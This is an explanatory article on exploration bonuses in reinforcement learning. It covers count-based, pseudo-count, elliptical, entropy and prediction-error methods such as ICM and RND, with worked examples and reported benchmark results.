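# Intrinsic and designer-specified rewards for exploration in reinforcement learning

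## Why agents need an exploration reward, and where it can come from

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, where a reward is a number it receives after an action. The agent learns from the rewards it has received, but in many tasks the reward for success is so rare that an agent acting at random almost never receives it. The usual remedy is to add a second reward for exploring. The agent's learner can compute this reward from its own records of what it has visited or cannot yet predict, or a designer can write code that computes it from facts about the environment that the agent does not observe.

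### States, returns and sparse rewards

At each step the environment is in some state, meaning everything about the situation that bears on what happens next. The agent receives an observation, which may show the whole state or only part of it, and chooses an action. The environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing, which gives each action a probability in each state. An episode is one run from a start to an end, such as one game or one attempt at a maze, and training can take millions of them. Over those episodes the learner adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, the sum of the rewards with later ones counting for less:

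return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for about 0.83 if it arrives on the twentieth step and less than 0.0001 if on the thousandth.

The task reward, which many papers call the extrinsic reward, is the reward for the outcome the designer wants. Some task rewards are dense, meaning they give the agent useful feedback at nearly every step. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a standard simulated walking task, where the reward combines survival, forward movement and a penalty for control effort. Other task rewards are sparse, such as a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else.

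Suppose an agent must make 20 binary choices in a row, one wrong choice ends the episode, and the task reward is 1 for getting all 20 right. An agent that chooses at random succeeds once in 2²⁰ episodes, or about once in a million. After 2²⁰ episodes, there is still a 37 per cent chance that it has never succeeded. Every failed episode has a return of zero, whether the agent went wrong at the first choice or the twentieth, so until it succeeds, the agent has no basis for preferring one policy to another. With 40 choices, it would succeed about once in 1.1 trillion episodes. ε-greedy, a simple and common exploration method, takes the best-known action most of the time and a random one occasionally. This helps little here because an agent that has never succeeded has no best-known action. *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* justifies adding a bonus on the same grounds, that ε-greedy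 exploration may need intractably many samples when rewards are sparse.

The agent could instead receive a bonus for reaching choice points it has seldom reached before. If it retraced the correct choices it had already found and guessed only at the next one, it would fail about once per choice and reach the end in about 21 episodes on average. The number of episodes this idealised search needs grows in proportion to the length of the chain, whereas the number needed by random action doubles with every added choice. A real learner changes its policy gradually and needs many repetitions.

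### The weighted sum

An exploration reward, or bonus, is any reward that a designer adds to the task reward to make the agent explore. The usual way to combine the two is a weighted sum at every step, which both Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, and *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) take as their starting point:

total reward = task reward + β × exploration reward

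The coefficient β sets the weight of the exploration reward relative to the task reward. Suppose success gives a reward of 1, each new place gives 0.1, and an episode leaves time for 50 new places. At β = 1, an agent can collect 5 by wandering, five times what it would get for finishing the task. At β = 0.01, wandering yields 0.05, which is enough to guide an agent that has found nothing better but too little to compete with success. At β = 0, only the task reward remains. Yu and colleagues give a variant that weights the exploration reward by λ and the task reward by 1 − λ. It ranks policies in the same way as β = λ/(1 − λ), except that λ = 1 removes the task reward.

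Researchers mostly fix the bonus weight β in advance and tune it by hand. *Quality-Aware Exploration Budget Allocation for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two reasons why one fixed value does badly. Tasks with sparse rewards need a much larger bonus than tasks with dense rewards, and a weight that helps learning early in a run hinders it later, when the policy needs only refinement. The paper proposes a schedule that lowers β as the team's return rises.

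Nguyen and Nguyen raise a third difficulty, which is that two states can earn the same bonus but lead to very different outcomes. They train a small network to set a separate β for each state, raising it where the weighted bonus correlates with the task reward that follows. They report faster and steadier learning than with a fixed weight on a set of small grid-world tasks with sparse rewards. The method is limited in the hardest cases, because until the agent has earned some task reward, the bonus has nothing to correlate with and the only remaining term in the formula pulls β towards a preset value. In the 20-choice example, the method would amount to a fixed β until the first success.

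### What the computation reads

The most useful way to classify exploration rewards is by the information used to compute them. An intrinsic reward uses only the agent's own observations, actions and learned models. For example, it might grow with the rarity of the current observation or with the error in the agent's prediction of that observation. A person defines a designer-specified reward for one environment, usually using instrumentation, which is code that reads the environment's internals, such as coordinates, memory, maps or event flags. For example, a programmer who wants an agent to open a certain door can reward the agent whenever the variable that stores the door's state changes to "open".

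Intrinsic and designer-specified rewards differ in what their author has to know about the environment. Someone can write a rarity bonus without knowing that the environment contains a door. A person still chooses the bonus's formula, so human authorship does not distinguish the two kinds of reward. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2020), which uses "intrinsic reward" more broadly for any signal that helps the agent learn, divides existing intrinsic rewards into those that depend on the task and those that do not, and notes that people typically design both by hand.

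The boundary between intrinsic and designer-specified rewards is not sharp, and a reward for visiting new map coordinates has features of both. In *Pokémon Red*, a video game that several groups have used as a test, *Pokemon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the agent a reward of 0.005 for each overworld coordinate it has not yet visited in the episode. This rule simply counts new locations, without referring to any town, door or goal. However, the coordinates come from the game's memory. *PokeRL* (2026), a similar project, lists the memory addresses that hold the player's two position values and the current map number. Its code uses these values to compute rewards and events but does not pass them directly to the policy. The same rule would give an intrinsic reward if it counted distinct screen images instead.

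### Singh, Lewis and Barto's continuum

There is an older argument that the line between intrinsic and extrinsic reward is one of degree, and it starts from animals. An obvious way to draw the line is to say that extrinsic rewards come from outside and intrinsic ones from inside. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, reject this, because every reward signal in an animal arises inside the animal, including the one that follows a meal. They ask instead which reward function would serve an agent best. Take an agent that learns, a range of environments, and a fitness function F that scores the agent's whole life. For each candidate reward function r, let the agent learn from r in a sampled environment, which produces a history h, and score that history. The optimal reward function is the candidate with the highest average score:

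r* = the r that maximises the average of F(h)

Fitness here represents the designer's goal. The candidate rewards include fitness itself, so the optimal reward can never do worse on average than using fitness as the reward, and in the experiments it did better.

In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent lives for 75,000 steps on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness increases only when it eats, and it cannot eat while thirsty. They tried 3,240 reward functions. Every one that beat the best purely food-based reward also penalised thirst, although drinking does not itself increase fitness. The size of the penalty mattered a good deal, and the best results came with a penalty near 0.04. Some rewards made freedom from thirst so valuable that the agent drank but ate too little.

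Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), ran a test in which the extra reward is an exploration reward proper. A worm lies at the end of one of three dead-end corridors, and when the agent eats it a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The agent sees a worm only when standing on it. The bonus for taking action a in state s is 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took that action in that state, so it is largest for things the agent has not done lately. Over lives of 10,000 steps the average number of worms eaten was:

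| Reward | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None (the agent acts at random) | 60.5 |
| Eating, weight 0.147, plus the bonus, weight 0.989 | 408.7 |

In the weighted sum, the best β was about 6.7. The agent rewarded only for eating did worse than chance because its planner assumes that the current observation is the whole state. Its model kept predicting worms where it had found them before, so it got stuck, and the bonus prevented this. The environment is tiny and built so that exploration is always necessary, so 6.7 is not a guide to the best β elsewhere. The explanation for why the bonus helped applies more widely. Singh and colleagues argue that a major function of intrinsic rewards is to make up for the agent's limitations, since an agent with unlimited time, an unchanging environment and a learner that converges on the best policy could manage with the task reward alone.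 How much a bonus helps therefore depends on the learner as well as on the environment.

They conclude that no hard and fast feature separates intrinsic from extrinsic reward. Eating contributes directly to success, play contributes remotely, and other rewarded behaviours fall in between. Their scale measures how directly the rewarded behaviour serves the goal, which doesn't always match what the code reads to compute the reward. A reward for new coordinates in *Pokémon Red* is about as remote from finishing the game as any novelty bonus, but it needs instrumentation. In the worm grid, the agent observes its own coordinates, so a bonus on positions is intrinsic. The same formula can therefore be intrinsic or not, depending on what the agent observes.

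Later work also searched for good rewards automatically. Zheng and colleagues replaced exhaustive search with gradient ascent on a neural network that computes the reward from the agent's entire history, including past task rewards. They adjusted the network to increase the task reward that an agent collects over its whole training period. The learned reward can be computed without access to the environment's internals, but it reflects knowledge of the tasks used to train it.

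Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, searched over rewards for four generic events: seeing a new view, picking up an object, dropping it, and toggling a door or box. Agents trained with the selected reward solved a task not used in the search in 4 of 20 runs, while agents trained with an older hand-designed reward solved it in 20 of 20. The older reward also gave bonuses for exploring, but on this task it rewarded pickups only for the key and door openings only for the door that began locked. This suggests that task knowledge helps, but the comparison covers only one task, and the two rewards also differed in whether agents could earn the same bonus more than once in an episode.

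### Proxies, and three questions to keep apart

Both kinds of exploration reward are proxy rewards, measurable rewards that stand in for what the designer ultimately wants. Task rewards are often proxies too, and Yu and colleagues describe reward models in general that way, but an exploration reward is a step further removed because it stands in for exploration, which in turn serves the task. Either kind can fail as a proxy. Zheng and colleagues point out that a slight misalignment in a hand-written task-dependent reward can lead to unintended and sometimes catastrophic results, and that a task-independent bonus may suit neither the task nor the way the agent learns.

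A rising total reward doesn't show whether the exploration reward produces exploration, whether that exploration helps with the task, or whether the final policy still does the task, so it helps to check each separately.

Researchers can check whether an agent explores by measuring its coverage, the share of reachable states or places it has visited. They can use true coordinates for this even if the reward does not, because the measurement does not affect the agent's incentives. The size of the bonus is a poor substitute for coverage, since an agent facing a noisy TV, a source of endless unpredictable observations, can keep collecting a bonus for surprise without going anywhere.

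Testing whether exploration helps requires a comparison with the same agent trained on the task reward alone, and preferably with random action too. In the worm grid, random movement raised the count from 1.1 to 60.5, so comparing only the first and last rows of the table would credit the bonus with some gains that any persistent movement would have brought. Another experiment by Singh and colleagues shows that exploration can help but can also go too far. Food sits in two closed boxes and escapes unless the agent eats just after opening one, and in one version there is no food for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best reward function rewarded opening boxes from the start, so the agent already knew how to reach and open them when food appeared. Others among the 54,000 candidates led agents to keep both boxes open even more of the time instead of stopping to eat.

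The direct way to check the final policy is to run it after training and count only the task reward. Some bonuses fade during training. Nguyen and Nguyen note that prediction errors shrink as states become familiar, and the bonus shrinks with them. A bonus that starts afresh each episode, like the *Pokémon Red* coordinate reward, still rewards a fully trained agent for every coordinate. A bonus may also divert agents from the task even when solving it remains the best policy under the total reward. Metoyer reports that this happened in an earlier study, where agents received a bounded exploration reward and had an action that easily reset the quantities behind it. The agents learned to use that action and stopped solving the task.

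## Rewards computed from visit counts and coverage

The simplest intrinsic reward needs only a table. In a small environment, the learner can list every state, record how often the agent has tried each action there, and pay more for the entries with the lowest numbers. An early relative, Sutton's Dyna-Q+ of 1991, recorded time instead of frequency. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes its bonus as proportional to the square root of the number of steps since the agent last tried an action in a state, so a neglected action kept gaining appeal. Later work mostly uses frequency, and the standard formula comes from Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*. If the agent has taken an action n times in a state, the bonus for taking it again is:

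bonus = β/√n

The bonus is β at n = 1, β/2 at n = 4 and β/10 at n = 100.

### Why the square root

The square root comes from a standard statistical bound on how far an average is likely to be from the true mean. For rewards between 0 and 1, Strehl and Littman use this bound to show that, after n tries, the true mean lies within √(ln(2/δ)/2n) of the average observed reward with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95 per cent confidence, this margin is about 1.36 after one try, 0.68 after four and 0.14 after a hundred. The margin shrinks at the same rate as the bonus, so adding a suitable bonus to the estimated value gives roughly the top of the confidence interval.

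An agent that picks the action with the highest total therefore acts as if each action were as good as is plausible given the data. The agent loses nothing if the chosen action really is that good. Otherwise, repeated tries raise n and narrow the interval until the agent chooses another action. The bonus also enters the equation that the learner uses to plan ahead, so a rarely tried action raises the value of the states that lead to it, and the agent will pass through familiar states to reach unfamiliar ones.

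Strehl and Littman prove that, with high probability, this method follows a policy clearly worse than the best one on only a limited number of steps. This limit is polynomial in the number of states and actions, the required accuracy and confidence, and the discount, so it doesn't double with each added choice the way random search time did in the 20-choice example.

A bonus of β/n shrinks too fast. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof by Kolter and Ng that no bonus capped at β/n can give this kind of guarantee, whatever the value of β. At n = 100, the bonus has fallen to a hundredth of its first value but the uncertainty only to a tenth, so the agent can stop trying a good action after a run of unlucky outcomes.

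### Why raw counts fail on images

Rewards based on visit counts depend on the agent returning to the same states. A black-and-white image of 42 by 42 pixels has about 10⁵³¹ possible versions, and an agent that learns from a screen seldom sees exactly the same one twice. Nearly every count is then 1 and nearly every step earns the full bonus, so the agent has no reason to prefer one direction to another. *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* gives the example of a household robot whose camera also picks up moving trees, clocks and a television, so that each image is unique even if the robot stands still.

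Researchers have therefore looked for quantities that behave like counts but carry over between similar observations.

### Hashing

One option is to count coarse descriptions. A hash function turns each observation into a short code, and the learner keeps its table of codes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an overview of the field, reports that Tang and colleagues tried simple hash functions and a learned one on Atari video games and simulated control tasks. Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025), in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, use a version named SimHash:

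code = sign(Aφ(s))

Here φ(s) is the embedding of the observation, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the image, and A is a matrix of random numbers with k rows. Each row defines a random plane, and the matching entry in the code is +1 or −1 depending on which side of that plane the embedding falls on. Two embeddings θ degrees apart fall on the same side of one plane with probability 1 − θ/180. Kayal and colleagues set k to 16, which gives 65,536 possible codes. Embeddings one degree apart then share a code about 91 per cent of the time, and embeddings ten degrees apart about 40 per cent.

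A larger k splits observations more finely. The planes are random, so the code reflects whatever varies most in the embedding, which may be unrelated to the task.

### Pseudo-counts

Bellemare and colleagues get a count from a density model, a model that gives each possible observation a probability based on what the agent has seen so far. Such a model can give a new screen a fairly high probability if it resembles old ones. Let ρ be the probability of an observation x just before the model trains on it, and ρ′ the probability just after. An ordinary table in which x has appeared N times out of n would give:

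ρ = N/n and ρ′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1)

The pseudo-count is the N that makes the table match the model. The first equation gives n = N/ρ. Putting that into the second and rearranging gives:

N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

Suppose the probability rises from 0.02 to 0.03. Then N = 0.02 × 0.97/0.01, or about 1.9, and n is 97. A table of counts would show the same rise if x had appeared about twice in 97 observations and then appeared once more. If the probability had risen only to 0.0201, the pseudo-count would have been about 196, because another observation changes the model less when it has already been trained on many similar screens.

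Bellemare and colleagues used a bonus of 0.05/√(N + 0.01), where N is the pseudo-count and the small constant prevents division by zero. The bonus is 0.5 for an entirely new state and about 0.036 for a state with a pseudo-count of 1.9.

They checked the estimate on *Freeway*, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a road. The agent alternated between waiting for 250,000 frames and walking up for 250,000. The pseudo-count for reaching the top was almost zero at the first crossing and grew roughly in line with the real count, even though the cars were in different places each time. It correctly stayed below the pseudo-count for the starting position. However, the chicken had actually been at the start about 140,000 times and at the top 1,285 times, and the pseudo-counts were only a fraction of these figures and in a different ratio.

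Even so, the bonus greatly improved the agent's performance on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with few rewards and many traps. Most agents published at the time scored close to zero. With the bonus, the agent learned to pass consistently through 15 of the 24 rooms in the first level within 50 million frames of training.

The density model has to meet some awkward requirements. Training on x must raise the probability of x, because the pseudo-count is negative if the probability falls and infinite if it stays the same. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) adds that the model must learn more slowly over time, just as each visit changes the frequencies in a table of counts less as the total grows. The model must also train exactly once on each visit, so it cannot be trained on batches of stored data the way neural networks usually are.

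### Coin-flip networks

Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris (2023), in *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, avoid density models. Each time the agent sees a state, the learner flips d coins, writes +1 or −1 for each, and stores the result as a label for that state. A neural network is trained to predict the label from the state. Because the same state gets different random labels on different visits, the best the network can do is predict their average.

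The size of that average gives an estimate of the count. After one visit, a coin's average is +1 or −1, so its square is 1. After two visits, the average is +1, 0, 0 or −1 with equal chance, so its expected square is 1/2. After n visits, the expected square is 1/n, because the sum of the flips has an expected square of n and averaging divides that by n². The mean of the squares over d coins is a less noisy estimate of 1/n than the square from one coin, and the bonus is the square root of that mean, or about 1/√n.

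The network's output tends to be near zero for states it was not trained on, which would imply a very large count and almost no bonus. Lobel and colleagues therefore add the output of a second network with fixed random weights, scaled so that a new state starts with a count of about 1. They also train more often on states that seem rare, because common states would otherwise dominate training.

In a grid world where the agent sees 84 by 84 pixel images, the coin-flip bonus was close to 1/√n after 100,000 steps, where n is the true visit count. A pseudo-count from PixelCNN, a neural density model, gave the same bonus to states visited once and states visited 25 times.

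Better counts didn't always improve exploration. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the coin-flip network did about as well as the PixelCNN pseudo-count and random network distillation, a bonus based on prediction error. It outperformed random network distillation when researchers made the environment more random, the setting where confidence intervals matter most. It also beat random network distillation on six of nine versions of simulated robot-arm tasks and tied on one. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) applies the same network to language models' reasoning.

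### The elliptical bonus

The elliptical bonus replaces the table with a matrix. *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*, whose method goes by the name E3B, computes an embedding φ for each state and adds up what the agent has seen so far in the episode:

C = sum of φφᵀ over earlier states + λI

bonus = φᵀC⁻¹φ

The term λI, a small multiple of the identity matrix, ensures that C always has an inverse. The bonus depends only on visit counts when φ is one-hot, meaning that each state has its own position in the list, with a 1 there and zeros elsewhere. C is then diagonal, and each state's diagonal entry is n + λ, where n is its number of earlier visits. The bonus is the matching entry of the inverse, 1/(n + λ), or roughly 1/n.

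With ordinary embeddings, a state can be partly new. Suppose embeddings have two numbers, λ = 1, and the agent has seen (1, 0) nine times. The diagonal entries of C are then 10 and 1. Another visit to (1, 0) earns a reward of 0.1, a state at (0, 1) earns 1, and one at (0.6, 0.8) earns 0.676. States in directions the agent has rarely covered earn more, and the method doesn't need states to repeat exactly.

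E3B's bonus shrinks as 1/n, a rate that Kolter and Ng showed to be too fast for a guarantee. The proofs concern counts that last for the whole of training, but E3B clears its matrix at the start of every episode. The bonus then recovers, so the fast decay matters less.

E3B learns φ by training a network to predict, from the embeddings of two successive states, which action the agent took between them. A tree moving outside the window doesn't help predict the action, so this training does little to make φ encode the tree's movement.

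### Rewarding even coverage

A different approach scores the whole distribution of visits at once. Let d(s) be the share of its time that the agent spends in state s. The entropy of this distribution is:

H = −sum of d(s) log d(s)

The entropy of an agent's state distribution is highest when the agent spends equal time in every state. With four rooms, an agent that spends 97 per cent of its time in one and 1 per cent in each of the others has an entropy of 0.17, while an agent that divides its time equally has the maximum, 1.39. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm that seeks to maximise this entropy, with no task reward. In each round, the algorithm estimates how the existing policies spend their time, trains a new policy on a reward that is higher in states they rarely visit, and adds that policy to the collection. The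 final behaviour is a random mixture of all the policies.

Apart from a constant, the entropy reward for one more visit to s is −log d(s), so within a single round the agent again seeks out rare states. Unlike a count bonus, this reward does not fade as visits accumulate. If an agent has visited each of two corridors 500,000 times, a bonus of 1/√n has fallen to 0.0014 in both, which leaves the agent free to pursue the task. The entropy reward depends on each corridor's share of visits rather than the total, so it is still 0.69 in both, and a designer who wants the agent to finish the task has to reduce its weight. The two rewards also favour different policies. With a count bonus, the agent goes to whichever corridor has the lower count and may choose the same one repeatedly for a while, whereas maximising entropy requires a policy, or a mixture of policies, that uses both equally.

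Images pose the same problem for d(s) as for counts. Kayal and colleagues note that some methods estimate the density of states and others use distances to nearest neighbours. The nearest-neighbour method measures the distance from each embedding in a batch to its k-th closest neighbour. A large distance means the agent has rarely visited nearby states. For embeddings at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 5 on a line, the distances to the closest neighbour are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 4.8. The average logarithm of these distances rises and falls with the entropy, so each state's reward can be the logarithm of its distance, which is highest for the isolated state.

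Maximum entropy reinforcement learning has a similar name, but it rewards the entropy of the agent's actions. An agent can choose actions unpredictably in each state while staying in a small part of the environment.

### Episodic and lifetime counts

A learner can keep its visit counts for all of training, which gives a lifetime bonus, or clear them at the start of each episode, which gives an episodic bonus like the coordinate reward in *Pokémon Red*. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) makes the same distinction and also examines NovelD, which combines the two. NovelD rewards the agent for moving to a state with greater lifetime novelty than the one it left, but only on the first visit to that state in the episode.

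Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023), in *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, give a simple example of how clearing the counts after each episode can hurt exploration. An agent starts at the entrance to several corridors, only one of which has a reward at its end, and an episode is just long enough to walk down one. The episodic bonus is the same for every corridor, so an agent that settles on one has no incentive to try another. With ten corridors, its chance of having picked the right one is one in ten. A lifetime bonus shrinks in the corridor the agent has been using until another corridor offers a larger bonus.

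They then tested this on a fixed map of corridors and dead ends, with bonuses based on the agent's position. The average reward over five runs was 0.96 with lifetime counts and 0.10 with episodic counts, though the episodic runs varied widely. The gap was much smaller on a fixed map of several rooms, with 0.99 for lifetime counts and 0.83 for episodic counts. Episodic counts do better when each episode has a new map.

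### Counts on grids and on images

Kayal and colleagues tested how much counting depends on the form of the observations. They used four tasks from MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with sparse rewards. In Empty the agent crosses a bare room, in FourRooms it searches connected rooms for a goal, in DoorKey it must first fetch a key and unlock a door, and in RedBlueDoors it must open two doors in the right order. The agent sees only the 7 by 7 squares in front of it. In one set of runs it receives them as a grid of codes for each object's type, colour and status, and in the other as a 56 by 56 pixel image.

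The learner was PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, either alone or with one of four intrinsic rewards. The count bonus was 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent had seen the exact observation (on grids) or its 16-entry SimHash code (on images) since training began. Each set-up ran for 40 million frames with five random seeds. The table gives the average number of frames before the agent first found the task reward.

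| Task | Observation | PPO alone | PPO with counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty 16×16 | grid codes | 15,452 | 18,428 |
| FourRooms | grid codes | 25,222 | 15,465 |
| RedBlueDoors | grid codes | 13,136 | 13,180 |
| DoorKey 16×16 | grid codes | 1,242,342 | 496,486 |
| Empty 16×16 | image | 48,256 | 71,132 |
| FourRooms | image | 6,057 | 7,561 |
| RedBlueDoors | image | 18,504 | 35,516 |
| DoorKey 8×8 | image | 31,430 | 93,494 |

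With grid codes, counting helped most on DoorKey, the task where the reward takes longest to find by chance. It also reached the highest return in the fewest frames on all four tasks. Its lead on DoorKey grew after the first success. An agent given a bonus for unpredictable actions found the first reward after 594,649 frames, not much later than with counts, but took 3,300,668 frames to find the third, compared with 783,075 with counts.

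With images, the average time to the first reward was longer with hashed counts than without them on every task, and returns were poor on most. But results varied widely between runs. For DoorKey on images, the standard deviations were 39,987 frames without the bonus and 75,207 with it, so five runs are too few to determine the size of the difference. The DoorKey maps also differ in size, so only comparisons within a row are fair.

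The authors kept their settings for grid codes, including β, when they moved to images. They also changed the observation and the counting method together, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from SimHash. They attribute the loss mainly to the difficulty of picking out the relevant features of an image. The results for another bonus, based on errors in predicting the next observation, are consistent with this. With that bonus, the agent needed 445,222 frames to find the first reward in DoorKey on images, so counting was not the only method that had trouble.

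### What the learner treats as the same state

Every count in this section depends on which observations are treated as the same. Counting exact images separates observations that should share a count. A count can also combine positions that should be separate. In MiniGrid's Empty room, many positions give the agent an identical view, so a learner that counts views cannot tell these positions apart.

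What the learner should count depends on the task. *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* tested NovelD on MiniHack, a set of tasks built on the dungeon game *NetHack*, where each observation includes a map, the agent's statistics and a text message. NovelD failed completely when it counted whole observations, because the statistics include a clock, so no observation ever repeated. When it counted the agent's positions, it solved a task that required crossing several rooms but failed on one named Freeze. When it counted messages, it solved Freeze but failed on the rooms task.

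The choice of what to count also matters. Henaff and colleagues ran a related test with a new map in every episode. On the rooms task, agents trained with the same bonus formula earned nothing when it used lifetime counts of positions and 0.99 when it used lifetime counts of messages.

In MiniHack, the agent observes both its position and the game's messages, so a bonus for counting either is intrinsic, but someone who knew the task had to choose which to count. E3B instead uses a learned embedding, which keeps the information that helps identify the agent's actions. In simple navigation tasks, E3B's bonus is close to an episodic count of positions, according to *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*. Learned features can still distinguish observations by details that don't matter, and an agent with a count bonus can then get stuck at a noisy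 TV too.

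## Rewards computed from prediction error and model uncertainty

Some methods train a model to predict something about the agent's experience and reward the agent where the model predicts badly, so they don't need an explicit rule for which observations count as the same. Neural networks usually predict better on inputs similar to their training data, so a poor prediction is a rough sign that the agent has found something unfamiliar. Poor predictions have other causes too, and the methods below differ mainly in which causes they reward.

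### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

Uncertainty is reducible if more data would remove it and irreducible if it comes from randomness that no amount of data removes. Many papers call these epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Take a fair coin, with tails coded as 0 and heads as 1, and a model that predicts a number p for the next flip. Its average squared error is:

½p² + ½(1 − p)² = 0.25 + (p − 0.5)²

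The term (p − 0.5)² is reducible because it falls to zero as the model learns that 0.5 is the best prediction. The remaining 0.25 is irreducible, so a reward equal to the error gives 0.25 per flip forever, whereas the reward for flipping a two-headed coin falls to zero once the model has learned to predict 1.

### Forward-model error in learned features

A forward model predicts the next observation from the current one and the agent's action. Its error on the next image is an obvious bonus, but then every unpredictable pixel earns reward. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, therefore introduced the intrinsic curiosity module (ICM), which predicts learned features instead of pixels. An encoder turns each state s into a list of 288 numbers, φ(s). The encoder learns in the same way as E3B's, through an inverse model that predicts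 the agent's action from φ(s) and φ(s′), where s′ is the next state. A forward model takes φ(s) and the action and makes a prediction, φ̂(s′), of the next features. The bonus is the forward model's error:

bonus = (η/2) × ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Here η scales the bonus, and the double bars mean the length of the difference between the two lists. The learner trains the networks on the agent's latest transitions, with a weight of 0.8 on the inverse model's loss and 0.2 on the forward model's. The bonus shrinks as the forward model is trained on more transitions of the same kind.

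As with E3B, training does little to make the encoder represent events unrelated to the agent's actions, such as a coin that flips by itself. But if the agent flips the coin, a change from heads to tails means it must have chosen to flip, so the face helps the inverse model and the features keep it. The forward model's error in predicting the coin is then irreducible. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta acknowledge in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) that these features fail when the agent is the source of the noise.

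Pathak and colleagues tested ICM on a nine-room map in *VizDoom*, a 3D game environment, where the only task reward was 1 for finding a vest. When the vest was 270 steps away by the best route, the agent never found it without a bonus and always found it with ICM. When the vest was 350 steps away, ICM reached a perfect score in 66 per cent of runs, and a version that predicted pixels never succeeded. They ran each method three times, so the 66 per cent probably means two runs. Agents given random numbers from several distributions in place of the bonus never reached the vest at the shorter distance, which helps rule out that any disturbance to the reward would have worked as well.

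An agent can perform worse as the bonus fades. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* with no reward except the bonus, then moved it to the third level. It covered an average distance of 319 there with no further training. After 1.5 million more iterations of training on the bonus, the average had fallen to about 98. The agent could not get past a certain point and already predicted everything before it well, so it received almost no reward and its policy slowly deteriorated.

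### Error in predicting a fixed random network

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, keep the prediction error but change what the model has to predict. Random network distillation (RND) uses two networks. The target network, f, has random weights that never change, and it turns an observation into a list of numbers. The learner trains the predictor network, f̂, to produce the same numbers from the same observation:

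bonus = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖²

The predictor receives the new observation itself. It doesn't receive the previous observation or the action, and it has no future event to forecast.

Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: the model has seen too few similar examples, the answer is random, the model lacks the information or capacity to get it right, or training has failed to find the best available model. A forward model's error can come from all four. The fixed target rules out randomness because it always gives the same answer for the same observation, and a predictor with the target's architecture has the information and capacity it needs. The remaining causes are a shortage of similar examples, which the bonus is meant to detect, and imperfect training.

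The result behaves much like a visit count. Burda and colleagues checked this on images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit, keeping the total fixed, then measured its error on unseen examples of that digit. The error fell as the number of training examples of that digit rose.

If a lever unexpectedly moves the agent between two rooms it knows well, a forward model makes a large error the first time, but random network distillation (RND) gives almost no reward because the agent arrives in a familiar room. Similarly, both faces of a coin soon become familiar, so the RND bonus tends to zero even though each flip remains unpredictable. *RLeXplore* (Yuan, Castanyer and colleagues, 2024), a software library and study covering eight intrinsic rewards, therefore groups RND with the count-based methods.

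Burda and colleagues also compared RND with a forecasting bonus, for which the predictor forecast the random features of the next observation from the current observation and action. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the final mean score was 8,152 with RND, 2,497 with no bonus and 400 with the forecasting bonus. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so the forecasting agent could not predict which room it would be in after a step at the boundary between two rooms, and it ended up moving back and forth across that boundary.

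RND's fixed target protects against random switching between familiar screens, but a screen that keeps showing new images can keep generating a bonus until the predictor generalises to them. OpenAI, which developed RND, therefore overstated its robustness in describing it as immune to the noisy-TV problem. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* puts RND among the methods that need massive amounts of data before they can reliably filter out noise.

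RND is also a less exact measure than a count. Its formula does not make the error equal 1/√n after n visits, and the error depends on the target's random weights. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) names this sensitivity to initialisation as one of two serious drawbacks. The other is that the predictor eventually imitates the target so well that the bonus disappears. The experiment on digits shows that ordinary training does not immediately produce a perfect copy, but it does not show that the error stays informative over a long run. In *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025), the target's output is sampled from a normal distribution instead of being fixed. This makes it possible to analyse how the bonus's statistics converge, but the analysis assumes that the distributions for different states are independent, and a neural network tends to give similar states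 similar distributions.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

Another way to leave out irreducible error is to train several forward models and reward the agent where their predictions differ. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta used five models with different starting weights. Each trains on its own random sample of the agent's transitions, drawn with replacement. With fᵢ(s, a) for the prediction of model i and f̄(s, a) for the average prediction, the bonus is the variance:

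bonus = average over models of ‖fᵢ(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖²

In unfamiliar parts of the environment, the models have little data in common and their predictions differ. With enough data, their predictions all approach the average outcome, even if individual outcomes are random. For the coin, every model ends up predicting 0.5 and the disagreement tends to zero.

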